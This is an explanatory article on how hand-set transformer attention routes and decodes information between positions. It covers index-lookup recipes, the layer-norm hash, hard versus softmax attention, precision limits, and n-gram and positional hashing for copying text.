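# Hand-constructed information routing and decoding in transformer attention

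## How an attention layer moves information between positions

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Nearly all of its arithmetic works on one vector at a time. The exception is the attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text by taking weighted averages.

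Training normally sets a transformer's numerical parameters. Some theorists instead set them by hand, or prove that suitable settings exist, to find out what the architecture can compute. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects these techniques from a scattered literature into a set of recipes. Because attention averages information from different positions, anyone who builds such a network must ensure that a message reaches the right position and that a later step can recover it from whatever arrived with it.

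### Positions and the residual stream

Each position in the input sequence holds one token and a vector that the model keeps for it. That vector starts as the sum of one vector for the token's identity and one for its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention step followed by a small feed-forward network that processes every position separately. The network multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds constants, replaces negative numbers with zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Such a network can compute the minimum of two numbers exactly. It can also compute any true/false function of m bits, although the simplest construction needs 2ᵐ hidden units.

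Both steps add their output to the vector at a position rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the "residual stream" and describes it as a communication channel. A layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and writes to it by adding a vector, which stays there until another layer subtracts it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while an attention head often works with 64 or 128, so different heads can write to separate parts of the stream without changing each other's output.

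Designers of hand-constructed transformers usually let each layer write only to coordinates that still hold zero, so that the network resembles a simple program that assigns each variable once and can read it on any later line.

### One attention head, with numbers

An attention layer contains one or more heads. At each position a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query (what is sought), a key (what is offered for matching) and a value (what is sent). Let the rows of the matrices Q, K and V be the queries, keys and values of all positions. The output of the head is then

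softmax(QKᵀ)V.

The score between receiver i and sender j is the inner product sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ. The softmax function turns the scores of receiver i into attention weights, αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ), and the head adds the vector Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ to the stream at position i. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) uses this form. Many other works divide each score by the square root of the key dimension, which makes no essential difference because a designer can fold any constant factor into the queries.

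In this example, three positions have the single numbers 10, 20 and 30 as their values, and we compute the output at position 3, whose query is (1, 2).

| Sender | Key | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 10 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 20 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 30 |

The output is 0.090 × 10 + 0.665 × 20 + 0.245 × 30, or about 21.5. Position 2 contributes the most because its key matches best, but the other two positions also affect the result. Language models usually add a mask that blocks attention to later positions. Position 3 is the last one here, so a mask would make no difference.

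Multiplying the query by 5 makes the scores 0, 10 and 5, and the output becomes 20.07. Multiplying it by 10 instead gives about 20.0005. Scaling up the scores makes the head more selective, but in exact arithmetic the other positions always keep some weight.

Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys alone determine where information comes from, while the value matrix determines what information moves. This separation is easy to see in the formula, and it lets a designer work on the two parts independently.

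### Addressing and decoding

A receiver's attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so a head can only return a weighted average of the values. If the values are single numbers, the output lies between the smallest and the largest.

This leaves a designer with two problems. The first is addressing, which means choosing queries and keys so that nearly all the weight lands on the intended senders, wherever they are in the text. The second is decoding, which remains a problem even when the addressing is perfect. If exactly two positions send the messages 7 and 9 to the same receiver, and each gets weight ½, the receiver receives 8. It would also receive 8 if the messages were 6 and 10, or if a single sender had sent 8. No feed-forward network, however large, can tell from that number alone which of these happened.

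Giving each sender its own coordinate would keep their messages separate. If one writes (7, 0) and the other (0, 9), the average is (3.5, 4.5), and doubling it restores both messages, provided the receiver's network can determine that there were two senders. But this takes one coordinate for every position that might send a message, so a text of a million tokens would need vectors with a million entries. Sanford and colleagues use far fewer coordinates when each receiver gets messages from only a few senders, by writing every message as several redundant copies of an addressed packet. This scheme and most addressing schemes depend on fitting many distinguishable things into few dimensions.

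### Near-orthogonal vectors and superposition

Two vectors are orthogonal if their inner product is zero. Orthogonal directions are ideal for storage because information written along one does not affect a reading along another, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m of them. Near-orthogonal vectors relax this condition. In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues require the inner product of any two different vectors to be at most some small ε in absolute value, and the inner product of each vector with itself to be at least 1 − ε. The number of vectors that fit then grows exponentially with m.

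Storing more items in a vector than it has dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that writing one item slightly changes the reading of others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a tiny model trained to compress five input numbers, called features, into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the model learned to store the two most important ones at right angles and drop the other three. When the features were mostly zero, it learned to store all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

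In the pentagon, neighbouring directions have an inner product of about 0.31, and directions two steps apart have one of about −0.81. If we number the directions 1 to 5 around the pentagon and store the value 1 along direction 1, the inner products with the five directions, in order, are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and replacing negative results with zero leaves a nonzero value only for feature 1.

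When the value 1 is stored along both directions 1 and 3, each reads 0.19, while direction 2, where nothing was stored, reads 0.62. The decoder therefore reports feature 2, which is absent. Storing the value 1 along neighbouring directions 1 and 2 avoids this error, since both read 1.31 and the other three readings are negative. Accurate decoding thus depends on which features are present at the same time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states in an informal proposition that decoding tolerates more features than dimensions if the directions of the features active together are nearly orthogonal.

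The pentagon's directions are not close to orthogonal, but higher-dimensional spaces have room for many more nearly orthogonal vectors. The *Cookbook* gives a simple way to construct them. If each of N vectors is filled with random entries of +1/√m or −1/√m, with m at least (12k/ε²) log(2N), the chance that any pair breaks the bound is at most 1/Nᵏ. For a million vectors with ε = ¼ and k = 1, m is 2,786. For a thousand vectors, m is 1,460, which is more dimensions than giving each vector its own coordinate would take, so the guarantee is useful only for larger sets. Halving ε quadruples m. Interference also adds up across items. With ε = ¼ and five other items of equal size in the vector, the worst-case interference is 1.25 times the size of the item being read.

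Trained models seem to face the same shortage of room. Elhage and colleagues (2021) calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Telling interference apart from meaningful structure in such a model is still an open problem. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) suspect it may be the main obstacle to analysing whole networks, though they label their note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, very preliminary.

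Another way to save space is to use a hash, a short code computed from an item and used in its place, either for matching or for deciding where to put something. A crude example is the last digit of a number, which gives 42 the code 2 and gives both 17 and 27 the code 7. A collision occurs when two different items receive the same code or land in the same storage slot. With ten codes and eleven different items, at least one collision is certain. Near-orthogonal vectors disturb every reading a little, whereas a hash of this kind causes no error until two items collide, and then a construction that uses only the code cannot tell them apart.

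### What counts as a construction

Claims that "a transformer can do X" rest on evidence of rather different kinds, and it is worth knowing which kind is on offer.

The most concrete kind of construction is a list of explicit weights. The *Cookbook*'s lookup recipes give every matrix in full, so a reader could type the numbers into a program and run it. However, some recipes let the parameters or the position vectors depend on the length of the text, and Yang and colleagues warn that without limits on how hard these values are to compute, a construction could "decide" problems that no computer can solve.

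A compiler translates programs written in a restricted language into weights, so one correctness proof covers every program in the language. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) does this for a logic that can count earlier positions with a given property. The logic is deliberately weakened so that ordinary softmax attention can carry it out. Other researchers had matched the stronger version only with an idealised form of attention.

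Existence proofs are the least detailed constructions. Sanford and colleagues allow the query, key and value at each position, and the final feed-forward network, to be arbitrary functions, which may differ from position to position. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) likewise defines a "generalized Transformer" as a collection of functions, without using matrices. Running such a model requires specifying the functions, and a real feed-forward network might have to be enormous to compute them.

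These proofs are still informative about communication because they allow any computation at each position and limit only how much information moves between positions. The width of the vectors sets that limit. Sanford and colleagues point out that if the vectors were as long as the text, one position could collect the entire input and use its arbitrary function to compute any answer, so the theorem would be trivial. The main content of such a theorem is therefore that a narrow vector suffices.

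### Hard attention

The idealised form of attention just mentioned is hard attention. A hard head gives all its weight to the position with the highest score. If several positions tie, they share the weight equally. This is known as average-hard attention, and it is what "hard attention" means from here on. A stricter variant, unique-hard attention, breaks ties by always choosing the leftmost or always choosing the rightmost of the tied positions. In the example above, a hard head would return exactly 20. With scores of 2, 2 and 1, it would return 15, the average of the first two values.

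*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) defines average-hard attention as the limit of softmax attention as the temperature τ, the number that divides the scores, goes to zero. Multiplying the query by 5 and then by 10 had the same effect as lowering τ. On a real computer, soft attention can reach this limit because small weights round to zero. It becomes hard attention once the score gap (the correct position's score minus the highest score among the wrong positions) is large enough that all the wrong weights round to zero.

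Proofs use hard attention because their tasks are discrete. A program that looks up a bit needs a 0 or a 1, but softmax always mixes in some of the values from other positions. This problem gets worse as the input grows, which *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) explains with a lemma of Michael Hahn's. In a soft-attention transformer with fixed parameters, bounded position vectors and per-position functions whose rate of change is bounded, changing one of n tokens moves any output by at most order 1/n. Under hard attention, the same change can move the output by a fixed amount, however long the text. A designer cannot chain two modules if the first produces answers that converge as n grows and the second needs a clear yes or no.

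A theorem about hard attention does not automatically hold for the softmax transformers people use. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) states that its results do not apply to softmax attention. The relation between hard and soft attention also depends on details such as numerical precision and the type of hard attention. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) proves that, at fixed precision, average-hard and soft attention are equally expressive, and both are less expressive than unique-hard attention.

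A designer can get around Hahn's lemma by dropping one of its assumptions. The options are to scale the scores up with the text length n, round intermediate results, use a form of normalisation that amplifies tiny differences, or let the position vectors grow with n. Yang, Chiang and colleagues prove that, with scaled scores, soft attention can approximate any average-hard transformer using the same parameters, if the temperature is somewhat below the score gap. In most published constructions, that gap shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/n. Its size depends on how the designer encodes the addresses.

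## Finding one position by its address

Suppose a position in the text has computed the number 10 and needs the value held at position 10. A programmer would write this lookup as v[10]. A single attention head can perform it if the receiving position's query scores higher against the key of position 10 than against every other key.

In the *Cookbook*, Yang and colleagues call this operation index lookup and give four recipes for it. In each recipe, every position holds a value, its own position number, and the number of the position it needs to look up. The query is computed from the number to look up, the key is computed from the position's own number, and the head returns the value from the matching position. The recipes differ in the address, the vector that encodes a position number. The address determines how many coordinates the lookup uses and how large the score gap is.

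### Addresses that grow with the text

The simplest choice is a one-hot address. If the longest text has N positions, the address of position j is a list of N numbers with a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. The inner product of two addresses is 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ, so the score gap is 1. Each position stores the address to look up, its own address and the value, which takes 2N + 1 coordinates.

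Near-orthogonal addresses need far fewer coordinates. The limits on their inner products make the gap at least 1 − 2ε, or ½ when ε is ¼. For a million positions, the random vectors described earlier have 2,786 entries, so the lookup takes 5,573 coordinates instead of 2,000,001.

Binary numbers are shorter still, since 20 binary digits can number a million positions. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) uses binary addresses to let a transformer simulate a computer's memory. With +1 and −1 as the digits, a 20-digit address has an inner product of 20 with itself and at most 18 with any other address, a gap of 2. (The paper states this inner-product test for the digits 0 and 1, but the test fails with those digits because 011 has an inner product of 2 with both itself and 111.) Scaling these addresses to unit length would reduce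 the gap to 0.1, but for a single lookup a designer can compensate by scaling up the queries. Near-orthogonal addresses are worth their extra width when one head has to read several positions at once.

### The quadratic score

Five coordinates are enough if the numbers in them can be large. In this recipe, which the *Cookbook* credits to Pablo Barceló and colleagues, position j stores both j and j². The query for number q is (q, 1) and the key of position j is (2j, −j²), so the score is

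2qj − j² = q² − (q − j)².

q² is the same for every sender, so the score depends only on the distance between j and q. For q = 10, positions 8 to 12 score 96, 99, 100, 99 and 96. The target always scores 1 more than its nearest neighbors, however long the text is, and positions further away score even lower.

The weakness of this recipe is that its numbers get very large. At position one million, j² is a trillion. Floating-point arithmetic with 32 bits represents every whole number exactly only up to 16,777,216, or 4,096², so beyond position 4,096 rounding can erase a gap of 1. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, also object to constructions that store j itself, because transformers rescale their vectors by layer normalisation and so cannot hold numbers that grow without limit.

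Fractions are easier for a transformer to compute than counts, because attention takes averages. If a head gives equal weight to the first i positions, x of which have the value 1 and the rest 0, its output is x/i. If only the first token has the value 1, the output is 1/i. Position i can therefore obtain x/i and 1/i, but the designer wants x.

Dividing the query by i still lets the quadratic score pick out the right position, because it divides every score by i, which shrinks the gaps between scores but leaves their ranking unchanged. Dividing each key (2j, −j²) by its own j would make the lookup fail, because the score would become 2q − j, which is always highest at position 1.

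### The layer-norm hash

Merrill and Sabharwal use layer normalisation to remove the unwanted denominators. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and then divides by their standard deviation. Merrill and Sabharwal's version divides by the vector's length instead, so the result has length 1.

To encode a number z, they apply this operation to (z, 1, −z, −1). The entries already average zero, so only the division has any effect. The squared length is 2z² + 2, which gives the layer-norm hash

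φ(z) = (z, 1, −z, −1) / √(2z² + 2).

The score between a query for q and a key for k is then

φ(q) · φ(k) = (2qk + 2) / √((2q² + 2)(2k² + 2)) = (qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

If the score equals 1, then (qk + 1)² = (q² + 1)(k² + 1). Multiplying out and cancelling leaves 2qk = q² + k², or (q − k)² = 0. The score therefore reaches its maximum of 1 only if q = k. A hard head with these queries and keys returns the value whose key is q, or the average of the values if several positions share that key. The lookup uses nine coordinates for any length of text, four for each of the two addresses and one for the value.

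The hash is also scale-invariant, because multiplying all four entries by the same positive number changes only the vector's length, and normalisation removes that change. Suppose the count of marked tokens is four at both position 10 and position 50. Position 10 holds the fractions 0.4 and 0.1, while position 50 holds 0.08 and 0.02. Normalising (0.4, 0.1, −0.4, −0.1) and (0.08, 0.02, −0.08, −0.02) gives the same vector, (0.686, 0.171, −0.686, −0.171), which is φ(4). The transformer can therefore detect that the counts match without computing the number 4 at either position. Normalising (1, 1/j, −1, −1/j) encodes a position's own number j in the same way, using only 1/j, so Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions work even in a transformer that receives no position vectors.

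The drawback is a small score gap. The score is the cosine of the angle between the directions (q, 1) and (k, 1). The directions for 0 and 1 are 45 degrees apart, but those for 10 and 11 are only half a degree apart, and the angle between consecutive numbers keeps shrinking as the numbers grow.

For q = 10 and k = 11, the score is 111 / √(101 × 122), or about 0.99996, which is about 0.00004 below the score for k = 10. Without scaling, softmax would give positions 10 and 11 almost exactly the same weight. To reduce the neighbour's weight to one hundredth of the target's, a designer must raise the gap between their scores to ln 100, or about 4.6, by multiplying the scores by roughly 113,000. The quadratic score needs a factor of only 4.6 for the same ratio.

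The *Cookbook* divides by the standard deviation instead of the length, which doubles the length of every hash and makes every gap four times as large. This does not change how quickly the gaps shrink as the addresses grow.

Layer normalisation is another complication, because it normally acts on a position's whole vector, so unrelated data stored there would change the scaling. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore assume a slightly modified architecture that multiplies the vector by a matrix before normalising it, which lets a layer select the four coordinates it needs. Li and colleagues note that two newer designs, which normalise what each layer writes to the residual stream, make this matrix unnecessary.

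The other detail is a small constant, often 0.00001, that practical implementations add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. Exact scale invariance requires this constant to be zero. For a count of 4 at position 1,000, the variance of the entries is only 0.0000085, so the constant would shrink the hash to about 68% of its intended length.

### Finding the latest entry, or none

Merrill and Sabharwal use the hash to make a transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer generates one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol in the current cell, the transformer looks up the token for the step when the machine last wrote to that cell.

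Several earlier tokens may have written to the same cell. These tokens share an address, so attention must select the most recent one. Merrill and Sabharwal subtract a small penalty from each score, with a larger penalty for older tokens. If the penalty were too large, a recent token with the wrong address could outscore an older one with the right address. They therefore prove that the hashes of i and i − 1 have an inner product of at most 1 − 1/(2i⁴), and they construct a penalty smaller than 1/(2i⁴) from the fractions 1/i, 1/(i − 1), 1/(i − 2) and 1/(i − 3).

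The machine may also never have written to the cell. A hard head always returns something, so it would return the value at the closest address. To detect this, Merrill and Sabharwal make each position send its address along with its value. If the returned address differs from the one requested, the transformer treats the cell as blank.

### Replacing hard attention with softmax

Hard attention selects the correct position however small the gap between its score and the next highest, while the error of softmax attention depends on the size of that gap. The *Cookbook* quotes a general bound from Edelman and colleagues: if the correct score exceeds all others by more than γ, the softmax weights differ from the hard ones by at most 2n·e^(−γ) in total, where n is the length of the text.

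If the values are bits, a total error of ¼ is harmless because a stored 0 comes back as at most ¼ and a stored 1 as at least ¾, and the feed-forward network can round both exactly. A designer can guarantee that the error is at most ¼ by scaling the queries until the gap is ln(8N), which is about 15.9 for a million positions.

This bound is pessimistic for the quadratic score, because it treats every wrong position as if it scored as high as the nearest one. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang and colleagues prove a tighter bound for scores that fall by at least γ with every step away from the target. The weights of the wrong positions then shrink at least as fast as a geometric series, so their sum stays bounded however many there are, and the error is at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value. Multiplying the quadratic score by 3 gives γ = 3 and limits the error for a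 bit to about 0.20, so rounding recovers the bit correctly in a text of any length.

The table compares the four recipes at a million positions. Under these bounds, a designer must multiply the scores by the factor in the last column to read a bit correctly.

| Address | Coordinates | Score gap | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 2,000,001 | 1 | 16 |
| Near-orthogonal, ε = ¼ | 5,573 | at least ½ | 32 |
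| Quadratic | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Layer-norm hash | 9 | about 5 × 10⁻²⁵ | about 3 × 10²⁵ |

The figure for the hash is for the worst case, which is telling apart the last two positions. The hash's gap depends on the addresses involved, so looking up position 10 is harder in a text of a million tokens than in a text of twenty only because there are more wrong positions to suppress.

Quadratic lookup also lets soft attention turn a fraction back into a whole number. Suppose position i holds c/i and 1/i, where c is a count of at least 1, and uses them as its query against the keys (2j, −j²). Each position j has its own number j as its value. The score peaks at j = c, so the head returns approximately c. Dividing the query by i reduces the gap between the highest score and the next to 1/i, but a temperature of 1/n raises it to n/i, which is at least 1. Multiplying the scores by a further factor of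 3 brings the output to within ¼ of c. The error stays this small even though the values can be as large as n, because the neighbours c − 1 and c + 1 get equal weight and their errors cancel unless c is at one end of the text.

Some lookups do not need a numerical address. To read the previous position, Yang and colleagues use two heads and a position vector that includes (−1)ʲ, which only records whether a position is odd or even. The first head gives higher scores to even positions and the second to odd ones, and a small bonus of j/(2n) gives the latest position in each group the highest score. At an odd position, the latest even position is the one just before it, so the feed-forward network uses the first head's output. At an even position, it uses the second head's output. The bonus separates neighbouring positions by only 1/(2n), so this method also needs scores that grow with n.

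Yang and colleagues show that soft attention, with rounding after every such step, can recognise any language that a masked unique-hard-attention transformer recognises. They either lower the temperature to 1/n or include n in the position vectors. They do not expect a factor smaller than n to work in general, because keeping a fixed gap between "yes" and "no" requires offsetting the 1/n limit in Hahn's lemma. Rounding cannot make their simulation of average-hard attention exact, because the values there may be arbitrary numbers.

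### Numerical precision

Limited precision can hurt, but it helps when the gap is large. In 32-bit arithmetic, e^(−104) rounds to zero, so softmax becomes hard attention once the gap reaches 104. For one-hot addresses, multiplying the scores by 104 is enough.

It hurts when the gap is so small that rounding erases it before softmax is applied. Li and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gap of the layer-norm hash for any two different whole numbers between 0 and T:

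gap ≥ 1 / (4(T² + 1)²).

Their proof starts from the identity

1 − (φ(q) · φ(k))² = (q − k)² / ((q² + 1)(k² + 1)).

Since q and k are different whole numbers, the numerator is at least 1, and the denominator is at most (T² + 1)². Taking a square root then gives a gap of at least 1/(2(T² + 1)²). The published bound is half of that, for convenience. For T = 11, that bound is 0.000017, and the true gap between 10 and 11 is about 2.4 times larger, at 0.000041. The bound still scales correctly with T, because the true gap between the two largest addresses also shrinks like 1/T⁴.

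A computer needs about 4 log₂N + 1 binary digits to distinguish two scores that differ by 1/(2N⁴), or 81 digits for a million positions. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorems allow this by letting the number of digits grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, but standard hardware formats have a fixed number of digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, and the score gap between neighbouring addresses falls below that spacing at position 54. In 64-bit arithmetic, this happens at about position 8,200. Beyond these positions, rounding errors determine which neighbour scores higher, and multiplying the scores by a larger factor does not restore the lost difference.

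Addresses with so few coordinates can have a larger gap if the designer knows N in advance. Placing N addresses at equal distances around a circle takes two coordinates each and gives a gap of about 20/N². For a million positions, the gap is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 40 trillion times larger than the hash's gap but still too small for 32-bit arithmetic. The hash's addresses are closer together because they have to leave room for every larger number, which also lets the hash work when the length of the text isn't known in advance.

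Li and colleagues compare two ways of encoding addresses. Binary addresses need only a fixed number of digits of precision, but the vectors must get wider as the text grows. With the layer-norm hash, the width stays fixed but the required precision grows. Their memory simulation with binary addresses has a total width that grows as the square of log n, because it uses one head per binary digit and each head is about log n wide.

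The hash causes another difficulty in that simulation. The model stores its memory by writing addresses and values as text, and a text token cannot carry a vector such as φ(v). The model therefore has to extract the binary digits of v from the hash, which Li and colleagues do by repeated halving. To halve v and round down, a position sends the query φ(v − 1) to positions with keys φ(2j) and values φ(j). If v is 11, the query is φ(10), which exactly matches the key for j = 5. If v is 10, the query is φ(9). The number 9 is halfway between 8 and 10, but the hashes of larger numbers are closer together in angle, so φ(10) is slightly closer to the query than φ(8) is, and the head again returns φ(5).

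To repeat this for every digit, the model must carry the halved number from one step to the next. Li and colleagues add either a recurrent layer or a way to pass vectors between steps to do this. They leave open whether an ordinary fixed-width transformer could run the simulation as efficiently.

### Is it really a hash?

The layer-norm hash fits part of the usual meaning of the word, since the construction compares short codes instead of the original numbers.

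The name is misleading in other respects, and "normalised address" would be more accurate. Ordinary hash functions discard information, so different inputs can collide, and designers usually want similar inputs to get very different codes. The layer-norm hash discards nothing in exact arithmetic, because dividing its first entry by its second gives back z. It also gives neighbouring numbers neighbouring codes, which the halving method depends on.

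Rounding can cause something like a collision, making two scores tie before it makes the codes identical. In 32-bit arithmetic, the second entries of φ(1000) and φ(1001) are about 0.0007071 and 0.0007064, so the codes are still clearly different, but their inner product differs from 1 by only 5 × 10⁻¹³, far less than the rounding error. If the two scores tie, a hard head returns the average of the values at positions 1,000 and 1,001. Hashes of token content, by contrast, can collide even in exact arithmetic.

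## Copying text by hashing context or position

To copy a passage, a model has to find its place in the source again after every token. The numerical addresses described above could do this, but the tokens just written also help identify the place. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) constructs a two-layer transformer that looks in the source for the last n tokens of the copy (a run of n consecutive tokens is called an n-gram) and outputs the token that came next there.

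### Matching the last n tokens

The input is a begin marker, a source text of L tokens and a copy marker. The model then generates the copy one token at a time, appending each token to the input for the next step.

The first layer collects the recent tokens at each position. Each head averages the vectors in a fixed window, regardless of their content. One head covers only the current token, the next covers the last two tokens, and so on up to n + 1. Jelassi and colleagues call this arrangement Hard-ALiBi, after ALiBi, an older scheme that gradually lowers the scores of more distant tokens. The feed-forward network then recovers the individual token vectors by subtracting multiples of the averages. For example, three times the average of the last three tokens, minus twice the average of the last two, is the vector of the token two places back. Each position can then use its own token as its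 value, the n tokens before it as its key, and the n tokens ending with its own as its query.

The second layer has a single head. If the copy so far ends in "ca", this head finds the position that has "ca" just before it and returns the token there.

The copy starts with fewer than n tokens to match. The first layer therefore flags the first n source tokens by their distance from the begin marker, and the first n steps of the copy by their distance from the copy marker. The second layer matches these flags instead.

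Suppose n = 2, every letter is a token and the source is "catnap". The flags supply "c" and "a", and n-gram matching supplies the rest.

| Copy so far | Query | Matching source position | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ca | ca | 3 | t |
| cat | at | 4 | n |
| catn | tn | 5 | a |
| catna | na | 6 | p |

The letter "a" occurs twice in "catnap", but no pair of letters does, so each query has exactly one match.

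In "catcab", the pair "ca" occurs twice, followed once by "t" and once by "b". When the model copies the third letter, both occurrences match perfectly, so the head returns the average of the vectors for "t" and "b". Jelassi and colleagues encode tokens as binary numbers with +1 and −1 as digits. If the letters a to z are numbered 0 to 25, this average is equally close to "b", "d", "r" and "t", so the model might output a letter that follows neither "ca". Even if it outputs "t", it will get the sixth letter wrong, because the copy itself then contains "ca" followed by "t", and "t" outweighs "b" by two matches to one. With n = 3, every context in "catcab" is unique and the copy is correct.

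Unlike the layer-norm hash, this code has a score gap that does not shrink as the text grows. An exact match scores n, and any other n-gram differs in at least one binary digit of one token. With 30 symbols, each token has five digits, and one wrong digit lowers the score by 0.4. For n = 5, the scaling factor in the proof is about 147, which is enough for softmax to pick out the right token in texts of up to 12 million tokens if no n-gram repeats.

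"Hash" is again a loose term, since different n-grams never share a code: the code is just the n tokens side by side. Two positions collide only if they have the same recent context. Redundant copies, another way to handle collisions, would not help if their codes also came from that context, because any function gives identical contexts identical codes.

### The chance of a repeated n-gram

Jelassi and colleagues prove that the probability of a copying error is lower than the probability that the source contains a repeated n-gram. This holds for any distribution of source texts whose lengths are between 2n and Dⁿ, where D is the number of symbols.

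The second probability is easy to bound if every token is random, with all symbols equally likely. Two given n-grams are then identical with probability D⁻ⁿ, even if they overlap. A text of length L has fewer than L² pairs of n-grams, so

P(error) < L² D⁻ⁿ.

For L = 1,000, D = 30 and n = 5, the bound is 1,000,000 / 24,300,000, or about 0.04. The number of pairs is closer to L²/2, so the chance of a repeat is about half that. With n = 4, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. With n = 6, it is 0.0014.

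Each extra token of context divides the bound by D, and doubling the length of the text multiplies it by 4. Keeping the bound below ε therefore takes about log(L²/ε) / log D tokens of context. For a text of a million tokens, n = 9 gives a bound of 0.05, and a text a thousand times longer needs four more tokens of context for a similar bound. Each added token requires one more windowed head and a fixed number of nonzero weights, so the parameter count grows logarithmically with the length of the text.

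A small alphabet makes repeats much more common. There are only 32 five-token binary strings, so any binary text of 37 tokens or more must repeat one. A random binary text of 1,000 tokens needs n = 25 for the same bound of 0.04. In repetitive text, the chance of a repeated n-gram can be close to 1, in which case the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

### Comparison with state space models

The construction works because a transformer keeps a key and a value for every token it has read. State space models instead read text one token at a time and keep only a memory of fixed size. Jelassi and colleagues prove that such a model fails to copy more than half of random strings if its memory has fewer than L log₂D − 1 bits. Its output after the copy marker depends only on the state of its memory, so it can reproduce at most as many strings as the memory has states.

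For 1,000 tokens and 30 symbols, the limit is about 4,900 bits, or just over 150 numbers of 32 bits each. Practical state space models can store far more than that, so the theorem does not show that they would fail at this length. Jelassi and colleagues therefore trained models to copy random strings of letters. They compared transformers with Mamba (a state space model) and an LSTM (an older recurrent network). The transformers and Mamba had about 160 million parameters each, and the LSTM had 40 million.

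On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers, and the LSTM did not learn the task. On strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed only ten times as many. In another experiment, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters. On longer strings, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost immediately, while a transformer with Hard-ALiBi heads remained almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

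To test whether this transformer had learned to match n-grams, the researchers overwrote part of each test string with a duplicate of another part. Duplicates of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy fell once they reached five. The model's accuracy also closely followed that of an ideal 5-gram matching program. The best version had six windowed heads per layer, as many as the construction uses for n = 5, although this may be a coincidence in a model with twelve layers. The test is good evidence that the model relies on short contexts, but it does not show which heads do the matching.

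Jelassi and colleagues found a similar difference in pretrained language models. They compared Pythia transformers and Mamba models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on the same collection of text. The smallest Pythia model was better than the largest Mamba model at retrieving a number from a phone book in the prompt when the book had 70 or more entries. It was also better at copying ordinary web text. When the words were in random order, the largest Mamba model never copied a 300-token passage correctly. Yet the Mamba models were slightly better than the Pythia models at predicting text in general.

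Memory seems to be the bottleneck. In a small lookup task, Mamba did poorly on long texts when the item to look up came after the text, but perfectly when the item came first, which let the model discard everything else as it read. These 2024 results are for early Mamba models, and Jelassi and colleagues recommended combining the two designs.

### Hashing the position instead

Matching n-grams fails on a text such as "aaaaaaaa" because the recent context doesn't show when to stop, even though every next letter is easy to predict. Jelassi and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring only the first L tokens of the output. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, count a copy as correct only if the model also stops in the right place, and they hash position instead of content.

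Their construction measures each position's distance from an anchor, which is the begin marker for the source and the copy marker for the copy. The k-th source token is at distance k, and the end-of-input marker follows the L source tokens at distance L + 1. After writing k tokens, the model looks for the position at distance k + 1. It copies the token there, or stops if it finds the end-of-input marker. The tokens already copied don't match because their distances are at most k.

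To compute these distances, the first layer rotates the values by an angle that depends on position, a technique Guo and colleagues credit to a 2025 blog post by Jianlin Su. Most current language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the queries and keys instead. This affects only the attention weights. In a run of identical tokens, all the values are the same, so shifting weight from one to another doesn't change the output.

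One such head represents distance as the position of a hand on a clock with q hours. The head puts all its weight on the anchor, whose value is a hand pointing at zero. If the anchor is at position j, the head turns the hand back by j hours before sending it, and the receiver at position t turns it forward by t hours. The hand then points to (t − j) mod q, the remainder when the distance from the anchor is divided by q.

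A single small clock soon repeats its readings, so the construction uses several, each with a different prime number of hours. With clocks of 5, 7, 11 and 13 hours, distance 1,000 gives the readings (0, 6, 10, 12) and distance 1,001 gives (1, 0, 0, 0). By the Chinese remainder theorem, no two distances below 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 give the same four readings. Distances exactly 5,005 apart give the same readings, so 6,006 also gives (1, 0, 0, 0).

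To find the next token, the second layer moves every hand of the query forward by one hour and compares it with the hands stored at each position. The score of position j for a query at distance k is

Σ_q [cos(2π(δⱼ − k − 1)/q) − 1],

where δⱼ is the distance of position j from its anchor and the sum runs over the clocks. The score is zero if all the hands agree and negative otherwise. With these four clocks, the closest wrong position differs by one hour on the 13-hour clock alone, which gives a score gap of 0.11.

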